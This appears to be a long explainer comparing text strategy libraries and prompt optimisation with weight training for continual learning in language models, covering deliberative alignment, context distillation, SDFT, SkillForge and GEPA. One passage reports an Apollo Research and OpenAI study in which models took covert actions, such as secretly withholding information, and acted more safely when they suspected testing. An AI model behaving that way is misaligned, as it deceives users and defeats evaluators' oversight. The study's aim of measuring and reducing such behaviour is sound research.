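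Advocates of training offer four main arguments. Prompts can only steer abilities the model already has. Training can combine signals too weak for anyone to write down. Trained behaviour needs no retrieval and takes no room in the context. It also persists when nobody supplies an instruction.

### Patel's saxophone students

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, set out a popular version of the case in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He imagines a music teacher who lets a student try the saxophone once, sends her away at the first mistake, and gives written notes about the mistake to the next student, who has also never played. However long the teacher refines the notes, nobody will learn to play. Patel thinks users of language models are in the same position. They can keep adjusting the system prompt, but this produces nothing like the improvement of a human employee.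 His own video editors became very good by noticing small things over months of work.

Two of the essay's observations come from Patel's daily use of these models. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first few suggestions are bad. After Patel rewrites a paragraph and shows the model the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph can be good, but the model loses this grasp of Patel's style when the session ends. Claude Code, a coding agent that condenses long sessions into summaries, often reversed an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary omitted the reason for the change.

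The coding example shows a real weakness of text, since a summary keeps only what its writer thought to include. The essay example is a case of in-context learning, so it counts in favour of text.

Storing the rewritten paragraphs and showing them again next time might be enough. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, made a similar argument in reply to Patel, calling continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" that better context management could largely solve.

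The saxophone analogy also assumes a beginner. A frozen model that reads a strategy library is often more like an experienced player with written advice on an unfamiliar piece, and such advice does help. The analogy fits best where the model lacks the underlying skill.

Patel has since changed the forecast more than the view of what holds models back. The 2025 essay gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, and that December *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) said human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI would speed up AI research (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), released eleven days later, still held that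 missing learning abilities make models less productive. Patel remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, but "it can't be my video editor".

Researchers disagree about how hard the gap is to close. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shared Patel's view, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks.

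### Can text add an ability?

With the weights θ fixed, a library can only produce behaviour from the set

B(θ) = { π_θ(· | x, c) : c fits in the context window }

Training changes θ, and so changes the set itself. This much is true by definition. The dispute is about how much B(θ) already contains.

A model with tools can already have many abilities for a prompt to draw on. On the Game of 24, the program in GPT-4o's Dynamic Cheatsheet library led the model to run code, which it could already do, and the result looked like a new ability.

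The case for training is stronger for smaller models. In the Berkeley-led paper's tests on chains of Gmail tasks, an untrained Qwen-8B completed no chain longer than one step. After it was trained to imitate a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains. But the researchers gave their ACE playbook to a different model, Qwen-32B, so the experiment doesn't show how Qwen-8B would have performed with a playbook.

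Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, since the model must sometimes succeed before GRPO can make success more common. Imitation learning is less constrained, because the examples can come from a better model or a person.

AI companies clearly believe that some skills have to be trained. Patel describes them paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He calls this pre-baking and sees it as a sign of weakness, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. A biologist told Patel that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it won't be profitable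 to build a training pipeline for every such detail of every job.

Patel's argument only partly supports fine-tuning as it exists, because the training Patel wants would learn from a few unstructured experiences, as a person does, whereas current methods need a prepared dataset or a grader. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thought the difference was one of degree. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt guessed that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would already work for Patel's podcasting tasks, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

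### Adding up weak signals

Some real patterns are too faint to see in any single case. In the invented shop example, suppose that half of all customers who report a broken kettle have a real fault, but 53% of those who mention limescale do. In 20 conversations that mention limescale, the shop would expect 10.6 real faults instead of 10, but chance alone moves that count up or down by about √(20 × 0.25) ≈ 2.2, so no reader of the transcripts could notice the difference. In 5,000 such conversations, the expected count is 2,650 instead of 2,500, and chance moves it by only about 35.

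More generally, a cue that shifts the odds from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ stands out from chance by k standard deviations only after about

n ≈ (k / 2δ)²

cases. For δ = 0.03 and k = 2, that is about 1,100. ACE writes its lessons after reading one attempt, and Training-Free GRPO after comparing five at a time. Gradient updates have no need to put a pattern into words. Each example moves the weights slightly, and movements in a consistent direction accumulate while random ones tend to cancel.

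For example, the code-completion model in Cursor learns from which suggested edits programmers accept. Each choice provides very little information, but the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

A system such as SAGE can run code to count patterns across many attempts and record the results, so a strategy library could include the sentence "Customers who mention limescale are slightly more likely to have a faulty kettle." But somebody must first think to count mentions of limescale. If 300 such cues each matter a little, the entry becomes a list of 300 coefficients, which a language model is unlikely to apply well just from reading them. The library could store a small prediction program instead, but fitting its coefficients is itself a form of training.

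One experiment supports training on faint signals, but only with a suitable method. When the Berkeley-led researchers had models predict share prices from company filings, one self-distillation method reached about 62% accuracy on future years. The prompt-based methods ACE and GEPA failed, but so did training with GRPO, and ordinary imitation stayed near chance. GRPO may reinforce the wrong answer if the reward is mostly noise.

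### Retrieval and room in the context

A lesson in a library has to reach the prompt before it can help. If retrieval finds the right entry with probability r, and the agent behaves correctly with probability a when it has the entry and b when it does not, the overall rate is

p = r·a + (1 − r)·b

In the shop, a is 0.9 and b is 0.25. If retrieval succeeds four times in five, r is 0.8 and p is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. Better wording in the entry cannot help when retrieval fails. A trained lesson does not have to be retrieved, so r does not apply. The model must still recognise the situation, but it uses the same weights to do this as to produce the answer.

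ACE avoids the problem by inserting its whole playbook, which sets r to 1 and uses more of the context. Patel's June 2026 essay puts a figure on what context costs in memory. While a model works, it keeps a set of stored numbers for every token it has read, called the KV cache, so that it need not process the earlier text again. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the cache grows by about 320 kilobytes per token. Training the same model stored far less per token:

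(70 billion weights × 16 bits) / 15 trillion training tokens ≈ 0.075 bits

The ratio is about 35 million to one. Dynamic Cheatsheet's library had reached 18,282 tokens before it collapsed. At 320 kilobytes a token, it would take up nearly 6 gigabytes of memory.

Patel argues against the idea that an AI could simply keep everything it experiences in an ever longer context. Supporters of the idea point out that many employees become useful only after about six months, and suggest that a future context window could hold six months of experience. Patel replies that the memory needed keeps growing with experience, while human learning compresses experience, which helps people generalise.

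The argument is much weaker against a strategy library, which also compresses information. A 20-token entry takes about 6 megabytes of cache, and only while a conversation is using it. Servers can compute the cache for a fixed opening text once and reuse it across requests. The figure of 0.075 bits is an average over a vast training set, most of which the model cannot recall, so it doesn't measure how many bits are needed to store one lesson reliably.

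Patel's stronger objection is to the notes themselves. Patel doubts that AIs can do whole jobs as well as people if all they can pass from one session to the next is files they write for themselves (*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026).

### Behaviour that must hold without instructions

A library entry works only in software that connects to the library. If the shop's engineers call the same model from a new program and forget to connect the library, the agent goes back to promising refunds before it checks the date. The shop can fix that program, but a company that releases a model to millions of developers cannot control the system prompts they write, and people who download an open-weight model may run it with none. A company that wants its model to refuse to help anyone build a weapon therefore has a strong reason to train the refusal into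 the weights.

OpenAI's method for this, *deliberative alignment*, begins with written text and ends with a change to the weights. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described it in *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), when OpenAI was applying it to its first reasoning models. These models write out a *chain of thought*, a stretch of working, before they answer. The method has four steps:

1. The developers take a model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. They show it a request together with the relevant safety policy, and have it reason about the policy before answering.
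2. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the reasoning and the answer. The developers keep the good examples.
3. They delete the policy from the prompt and train the model to imitate the reasoning and answers that remain.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning. A grader with access to the policy scores the answers but does not see the chain of thought, which avoids rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looks good.

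The deletion in step 3 does the essential work. Let P be the policy, z the chain of thought and y the answer. The examples come from a model that has P in front of it, and the training loss leaves P out:

(z, y) sampled from π_θ₀(· | x, P)

L(θ) = −log π_θ(z, y | x)

To make this loss small, the model has to produce reasoning based on the policy without reading it. For example, a customer might ask a shop's agent to write a false receipt. In step 1, the agent reads a rule that it may not forge documents but may explain how returns work. It reasons from that rule, refuses to write the receipt, and offers to explain returns. After step 3, it should recall the rule without being shown it.

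Guan and colleagues reported that the method made models both harder to trick into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests, two aims that often conflict. Some of the improvement over earlier models such as GPT-4o may come from the models reasoning at length before answering.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train two models not to take *covert actions*, such as secretly withholding relevant information from a user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred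 because the models suspected they were being tested, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

Anthropic and OpenAI now train on much broader documents. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses it in training, and Claude helps generate training examples from it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which was reorganised around five values in October 2026, describes how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI says it is exploring training methods that would teach models why those principles matter. Both companies give a similar reason for explaining values instead of only listing rules: a model needs judgement in situations the rules don't cover.

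In each case people write and revise the values as text, then use training to build them into the weights. The text is only a statement of what the developers intended, so nobody can confirm by reading it that the weights match. Later fine-tuning can also weaken the effects of safety training.

### Forgetting, private data and replaced models

Defenders of text libraries answer that weight updates are poorly suited to lessons that keep arriving. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described the difficulty in a discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026. According to 张's Chinese news report of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates by imitation or distillation, a model begins to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of those abilities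 but also adds little new knowledge.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this kind of forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton has a commercial interest in the claim, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually. A text library can also lose information, as Dynamic Cheatsheet's collapse showed, but an engineer can restore an earlier copy.

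Developers face a harder choice with private data. Letta's warning about mixing users' experience in shared weights applies to Patel's hope for models that improve from their work with every user in the world. Suppose the maker of the shop's agent serves 50 competing shops and trains one model on all their conversations. One shop's confidential price from a supplier might then appear in an answer to another shop. Giving each shop its own LoRA would keep the data apart, but each LoRA would learn only from that shop's conversations.

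Gradient updates are weakest when a model has to learn from one company's data alone. Dwarkesh Patel, of the Dwarkesh Podcast, concedes that they need far more data than in-context learning, and that the online-learning models companies have shipped learn the same thing across millions of users. Cursor's model succeeds because everyone's accepted edits serve one objective. Patel writes that a shared training run can't include how a particular company organises its work. The strength of training on weak signals thus depends on pooling data, which creates the privacy risk. A library shared between shops could also leak the supplier's price, but a person can read an entry and remove the price before sharing it.

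Replacing the model also discards what training added to the old one. The shop would still have its example conversations and its grader, and could use them to train the new model. But it would have to pay for the training and check the results again each time, and it could retrain only if the new model's maker allowed fine-tuning. The participants in the September discussion expected the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week and eventually a day, which would make repeated training harder for a customer to sustain.

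The companies that build the models, by contrast, train each new one anyway and can include their values and common skills in the process. However, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers sooner or later train a new base model.

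## The case for learning in text first and training it into the weights later

The case for text is mostly that a lesson is quick to write and correct while it is being learned, and the case for weights is mostly that the lesson takes little compute to use afterwards. This suggests starting each lesson as text and training it into the weights once it has been shown to work.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) takes roughly this position. It proposes keeping most of what an agent learns in external memory, and describes weight updates as attractive for knowledge and skills that are stable, often reused and well tested. *Cortex* (2026) compares the process to a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus records experience quickly and the neocortex absorbs it slowly through replay.

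A more practical reason is that agents often fail to open the text they have. Agents loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2% of the attempts that *SkillCore* (2026) collected. Those attempts succeeded more often than the rest, though this may be partly because agents opened skills on tasks that suited them. *SkillCore* proposes training the widely useful procedures into the weights, so that agents can use them without opening a skill.

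### Context distillation

Context distillation is the usual way to train a text strategy into a model's weights. It uses two copies of the model. The *teacher* receives the strategy c along with the request x, and the *student* receives only x. Training adjusts the student's weights until its output probabilities match the teacher's. Deliberative alignment also removes a text from the prompt, but it trains the model to imitate selected answers produced with that text instead of matching probabilities.

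The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write T(y) = π_θ₀(y | x, c) for the teacher and S(y) = π_θ(y | x) for the student. Then

D(T ‖ S) = Σ_y T(y) · ln(T(y) / S(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

Suppose the shop's agent can open a refund conversation in only two ways, by looking up the order or by promising a refund. With the entry in its prompt, the teacher chooses these with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The student began at 0.25 and 0.75, and some training has brought it to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is now

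0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ 0.730 − 0.179 ≈ 0.55 nats

The teacher, with the strategy entry in its prompt, checks the date with probability 0.9, and the student is trained to match it without the entry. The KL divergence from teacher to student is about 0.95 nats at the start, falls to about 0.04 when the student checks the date with probability 0.8, and reaches zero at 0.9, where training has nothing left to correct. The student then also makes the teacher's mistake of not checking one time in ten, because it is trained to match the teacher's behaviour rather than the correct answer.

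An answer has many tokens, so training compares the two distributions at each token and averages the results. For an agent, the conversation also includes responses from tools and websites. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) points out that these responses follow the same rules whether the teacher or the student is acting, so training only has to match the model's own choices.

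Developers must also choose which requests x to train on. If every practice conversation is about refunds, the student could learn to look up an order even when someone asks about opening hours. Including ordinary requests, where the entry doesn't change the teacher's behaviour, trains the student to keep handling them as before.

### Training on the student's own outputs

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher on a set of answers, which the teacher writes in *off-policy* distillation and the student writes in *on-policy* distillation. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that the difference matters because the student, in use, will produce partial answers that the teacher seldom produces, and off-policy training never shows it how to continue them.

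The shop's agent might open with "Of course, I'll refund that for you". The teacher rarely writes this, so its answers contain few examples of how to continue from there. In on-policy training, the student makes the promise itself and then learns from what the teacher would write next. With the entry in its prompt, the teacher would probably say that it must check the purchase date first. The student learns to recover from the mistake as well as to avoid it.

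Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, applied this to written lessons at Microsoft Research. Their procedure follows the text-first plan closely:

1. A model solves 30 problems and writes general lessons from its own solutions, without seeing the correct answers.
2. Software joins the lessons into one list. Repeating the process gives 300 candidate lists, and the researchers can test these on other problems and keep the best.
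3. A frozen teacher reads the chosen list. The student attempts new problems without it, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

Ye and colleagues use the *reverse* divergence, D(S ‖ T), which weights each output by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. In the refund example it is about 0.75 nats. They prefer it because it makes a student concentrate on answers that are likely under the teacher, whereas the forward version pushes a small student to cover everything the teacher might output.

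The table gives their results with the best list of lessons. Frozen Lake and Sokoban are text-based puzzle games, with some rules left out for the model to discover.

| Task | Model alone | Lessons in the prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Qwen3-8B) | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake (Qwen3-1.7B) | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
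| Sokoban (Qwen3-4B) | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

The students did slightly better without the lessons than the original models did with them. This doesn't show that a lesson works better in the weights than in the prompt, because the students had practised on thousands of further problems, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also saved each student every two steps and reported the version with the highest test score, which inflates the scores for both kinds of distillation. It is safer to conclude that the students kept the benefit of the lessons without the text in the prompt.

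When the teacher's weights changed along with the student's, the Sokoban score was 18.8% instead of 53.9%, and training sometimes broke down altogether.

### SDFT

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning*, or SDFT, which puts a worked example in the teacher's prompt instead of a general lesson. The method uses the same data as ordinary imitation, requests paired with good answers. The student answers each request without help. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also includes the good answer and an instruction to give a response of its own. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student towards those probabilities.

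The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The theory behind SDFT uses the reverse divergence, but Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the forward divergence.

They also show that the theoretical version is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of

r(y) = ln π(y | x, c) − ln π(y | x)

The reward is high for outputs that the good answer makes more likely. In the refund example, it is ln(0.9 / 0.4) ≈ +0.81 for the lookup and ln(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ −1.79 for the promise. The student's average reward is 0.4 × 0.81 − 0.6 × 1.79 ≈ −0.75, which is the negative of the reverse divergence. Raising the average reward therefore reduces the divergence by the same amount.

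The text in the teacher's prompt thus replaces the grader, and it assigns credit more precisely than GRPO did. GRPO gave a friendly greeting the same credit as the lookup that followed it, whereas this method gives no credit to a greeting that has the same probability under the teacher and the student. It also needs only one rollout per request.

SDFT works only if the model makes good use of the example in its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 42% of requests on its own and 100% with the good answer in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of its chains of thought and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests it wasn't just copying the answers. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary imitation with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. Larger models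 learn more from their context, so they make better teachers.

SDFT is especially useful when the examples contain answers but no reasoning. Training Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, to imitate short medical answers reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. Using SDFT instead raised accuracy to 43.7% and preserved most of the responses' length, because the teacher still reasoned in its usual way. When a model learned three new skills in sequence, SDFT also preserved the earlier ones better than imitation did.

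The student can pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher, such as beginning answers with "Based on the text..." when there is no text, which some students did. Ignoring the first few tokens during training largely removed this habit, though Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic fix. They also found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, since an example in the prompt doesn't change the teacher that much. A complete answer to the current request is much stronger guidance than a library entry such as "look up the purchase date", so the experiments by Ye and colleagues are closer to what a strategy library would need.

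### Training on a statement or on the behaviour it produces

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, October 2026) suggests that the simpler method of training the model on the entry itself, as one more sentence of training text, can fail completely. The study used 24 possible rules about sets of three whole numbers. In each game, a program asked yes-or-no questions about examples until it had identified the hidden rule. Saka then tried two ways of storing the rule in the model's weights.

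For the *text write*, the model trained for 20 passes to predict the rule's words. For the *behaviour write*, the model judged new examples with the rule in its prompt, then trained to give the same judgements without the rule. This is context distillation with a yes-or-no output.

The score in the next table is the chance that the model ranks an example that fits the rule higher than one that does not, so guessing gives about 0.5. The trained models' test prompts did not include the rule.

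| Training | Games | Chance | Rule in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text write, Qwen3-8B | 30 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour write to the same weights, Qwen3-8B | 20 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour write to a LoRA, Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Behaviour write to a LoRA, Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Training the model on a statement of the rule left it able to recite the rule perfectly but unable to apply it. When it was trained on examples of the behaviour instead, it did almost as well as a model with the rule in its prompt. Some of the difference may come from the training data, since the examples were many and varied, while the statement was the same each time. However, adding the evidence from the questions to the statement did not help.

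Saka also measured damage to other skills. The two LoRA runs in the table slightly reduced the model's ability to follow a different rule in its prompt, from 0.82 to 0.81 and from 0.85 to 0.83. Training four times as fast on correct labels raised the score on the stored rule to 0.995, so a developer who tested only that rule would have preferred this version, but the score on other rules fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

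On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a behaviour write changed accuracy by no more than 1.5 points, while writing 30 facts as text cut it from 86.5% to 48.5%. The model lost about 24 of those 38 points because it stopped marking its final answer in the required format, and the other 14 because it reasoned worse. This comparison is less fair than the one in the table, because the facts were added in 30 successive writes to a 4-billion-weight model, while the behaviour was added in a single write to an 8-billion-weight model.

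Distillation also can't improve on text that doesn't help. On CaseHOLD, a test of legal reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% alone and 66.5% with examples in its prompt. Distilling the judgements it made with the examples gave 65.5%, while training on 1,024 correct answers gave 77.5%. This is a good reason to test a library entry before training it into the weights.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, asked whether a model could be prepared so that training on a text would work as well as reading it. Let q be a question about a text c. A single training step on c changes the weights to

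θ′ = θ − η∇L(c, θ)

where L is the ordinary loss for predicting the words of c and η sets the size of the step. An outer round of training then adjusts the starting weights θ over many pairs of texts and questions, so that the model with weights θ′ answers q as the original model would with c in its prompt.

With Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, this method worked very well for simple invented facts about people. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the model did better when it could read the passage than after ordinary training on it, and the method closed only about a quarter of that gap. When the task was to predict the continuation of Wikipedia text, it closed about half of the gap. Restricting the updates to a LoRA helped considerably on SQuAD. In a version that trained on the correct answers, it raised accuracy from 58.6% to 72.0%, compared with 87.7% when the model could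 read the passage.

The method fell short of prompting in two ways. A prompt can hold several passages, but the prepared model's SQuAD accuracy fell from 57.2% after one passage to 39.6% after 16, below the 42.6% of an unprepared model. Preparing the model for 16 passages raised the 39.6% only to 46.6%. The model's new ability to learn from text was also narrow, since preparing it on Wikipedia continuations barely improved its results on SQuAD questions. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas think training on more varied data would help. Until then, context distillation is more dependable, because it trains directly on how the lesson should change the model's answers.

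### Training a model to write better lessons

Training can also improve the library while the lessons stay in text. Letta's proposed memory model would do this, and Shalev, Ding and Jamnik tested a similar idea in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026). A *reflector* reads an agent's system prompt and its last three or five attempts, then writes a better prompt. Both models start as Qwen2.5-7B, but only the reflector is trained.

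The researchers trained the reflector with GRPO. The reflector writes eight candidate prompts, the agent repeats the same tasks with each, and each prompt's reward is the agent's average success. The researchers then tested the reflector on kinds of task it had never seen, to check that it had not just memorised good prompts for familiar ones. In ALFWorld, for example, the training tasks included heating and cleaning objects, and the test tasks included cooling them.

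On the cooling tasks, when the reflector read three attempts at a time, the agent succeeded 13.3% of the time with its initial prompt, 42.4% with the best prompt from an untrained reflector and 49.2% with the best from a trained one. On tasks that required placing two objects, the figures were 27.7%, 34.6% and 42.5%. The trained reflector did better than the untrained one in 11 of the 12 comparisons across ALFWorld and MiniHack, a set of small grid-world games.

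In the cooling tasks, most of the gain came from an ability the model already had. Shalev and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts on the same tasks they used to report the score, so the figures with either reflector are somewhat high. The skill carried over unevenly to ALFWorld, a different benchmark. A reflector trained on MiniHack with five attempts at a time beat the untrained one on four of six kinds of ALFWorld task, but one trained with three attempts at a time did worse on all six.

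### Training the library and the weights together

An agent can also learn to write and use a library during the same training. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, ACL 2026) introduces a method for this called SAGE, which is unrelated to the error-counting system of the same name. Ordinary GRPO scores each task separately, so it doesn't reward an agent for saving a skill that will be useful only later. In SAGE, each rollout is a chain of similar tasks, and skills from earlier tasks are available in later ones. The agent receives an extra reward tied to its skills.

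On AppWorld, SAGE completed 8.9% more scenarios than the baseline, while taking 26% fewer steps and generating 59% fewer tokens. The model was first trained on expert examples, which could explain some of its success, but SAGE also beat ordinary GRPO when both had this training, according to the 2025 preprint. The researchers tested it only on AppWorld, where tasks come in related groups that suit the method.

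As an agent improves, some of its old lessons can start to get in the way. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, call this *delayed obsolescence* and built a system, SkillForge, that revises the library during reinforcement learning. It starts by removing skills that work badly for the untrained model, then fine-tunes the model on successful attempts that used the remaining ones. During the GRPO training that follows, it tracks each skill's *fitness*:

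fitness = successful attempts with the skill / all attempts with the skill

The method updates the library every ten training steps. New skills begin on trial and become active after enough use. An active skill becomes stable if its fitness reaches 0.7 and is removed if its fitness falls below 0.4. A stable skill that declines must return to active status before it can be removed. For skills in the middle range, a separate model reads recent failures and writes improved versions.

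| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a library | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| SkillRL, which trains with a library but rarely removes skills | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| SkillForge without its library updates | 89.8% | 72.6% |
| SkillForge | 92.4% | 78.4% |

On ALFWorld, having a library during training was associated with a larger gain than managing it well. The 2.5-point lead over SkillRL on that benchmark is modest for an experiment with one training run per method. But the records of discarded skills support the idea of delayed obsolescence. Of 318 removals, 57% were of skills that had once been stable, and fitness had fallen by an average of 0.28 from its peak. The most common problem was rigidity, where a fixed procedure interfered with an agent that could now do better without it.

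Fitness is a rather blunt measure. It counts all attempts since the start, so a skill that succeeded in 40 of its first 50 uses would need more than 50 consecutive failures to fall below 0.4. Unlike EvoLib, it also doesn't compare attempts with and without the skill, so a useful skill for hard tasks may look worse than a useless one for easy tasks. Ge and colleagues checked their removals against a method that isolates each skill's effect, and the two agreed 93% of the time.

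SkillForge and SAGE leave the agent dependent on its library. *Fast-Slow Training* also keeps the text, but uses it to reduce how much the weights must change. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between optimising prompts and training the weights. The prompt optimiser GEPA writes four or eight different prompts, and the model then gets six steps of reinforcement learning with rollouts spread across them. The prompts can absorb details of the task quickly, so the weights can learn what helps more generally.

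Learning in text and weights together matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in one-third as many training steps on two tasks, and in about 70% as many on a third. At equal scores, the model's behaviour had changed up to 70% less from the original, as measured by KL divergence. These results are better evidence for learning in both at once than for moving lessons from one to the other.

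### Withdrawing the text

Some methods remove the library during training. *SKILL0* (2026) puts skills in the prompt during reinforcement learning and withdraws each one when it no longer helps. *SIRI* (2026) takes attempts where skills improved the result, trains the model to repeat the same actions without the skills, and then discards the library. *SKILLC* (2026) points out that when skills are removed on a fixed schedule, every rollout in a group may have the same skills in its prompt, and training then cannot distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that is only following the text. *SKILLC* uses the contrast between attempts with and without skills as part of the training signal.

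It is hard to tell when a model no longer needs a skill. If removing the entry makes no difference, the model may have learned the lesson, or it may fail with or without the entry. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that a published rule based only on this difference, with one test task per skill, discarded over half of the skills for which the model failed either way. They propose discarding a skill only if the model scores high without it. The test must also be one on which the skill helps some other model, since nearly half of the high scores came from tasks where it helped none. For the shop, this means withholding the entry about purchase dates and checking that the agent still looks them up, using conversations where a weaker agent needs the reminder.

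Passing that test also makes the lesson harder to remove. Suppose the shop's software later starts checking dates automatically, so that the agent's lookup only delays the customer. If the lesson is still an entry, an engineer can delete it. If training has moved it into the weights, deleting the entry changes nothing, because the agent has learned to work without it. The engineer could remove a LoRA, but this would also remove every other lesson trained into it. The engineer could instead train against the habit or, if the shop has kept the original entries and training data, retrain from older weights without that lesson. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that training can turn passing feedback or an agent's own errors into lasting behaviour whose source is then much harder to trace.

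## How much each method improves a model, and at what cost

Two papers from 2025 provide most of the evidence that prompt text can match or beat reinforcement learning. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, found that rewriting a model's prompts beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares an $18 library with training runs that cost $10,000 or more. In both papers, the detailed results support a narrower claim than the headline one.

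### How GEPA improves a prompt

GEPA evolves prompts rather than a strategy library. It produces a fixed set of instructions that is included in every request, so there are no separate entries to retrieve, add or delete. An application that calls the model several times may need several prompts. For example, a question-answering system might have the model write a search query, summarise the results and then write a second query.

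GEPA calls a complete set of prompts a *candidate*. It starts with one simple candidate and repeats four steps:

1. Software picks a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts to change.
2. The model attempts three training tasks with that candidate. The software keeps the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback from the grader, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call the rewrite a *mutation*.
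4. The model attempts the same three tasks with the new prompt. If the score improves, the new candidate joins the pool, and the software scores it on a larger set of validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

Always choosing the current best candidate in step 1 can trap the search, because every rewrite then starts from the same idea. GEPA instead chooses from a *Pareto set*, which contains the candidates that score highest on at least one validation task, minus any that another candidate matches or beats on every task. Suppose the shop has four validation conversations, and prompt A does best on three of them and prompt B on the fourth, which concerns a damaged parcel. GEPA builds on A three times in four and on B one time in four, so later rewrites can still use what B does well with damaged parcels. On four benchmarks,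 this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best candidate.

The resulting prompts can be detailed. In one system, the original instruction for the second search was one line naming the inputs and output. GEPA's version adds that the first search usually covers only part of the question, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the new query should name the region. A library entry could contain the same advice, so GEPA's results are relevant to learned text in general, but they do not show whether a system can find the right entry or keep a growing library in order.

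### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B for both methods. HotpotQA and HoVer require searching Wikipedia in several steps. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit, and PUPA tests whether it can get help from an outside model without revealing private details. The other two are mathematics tests.

| Benchmark | Before learning | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
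|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

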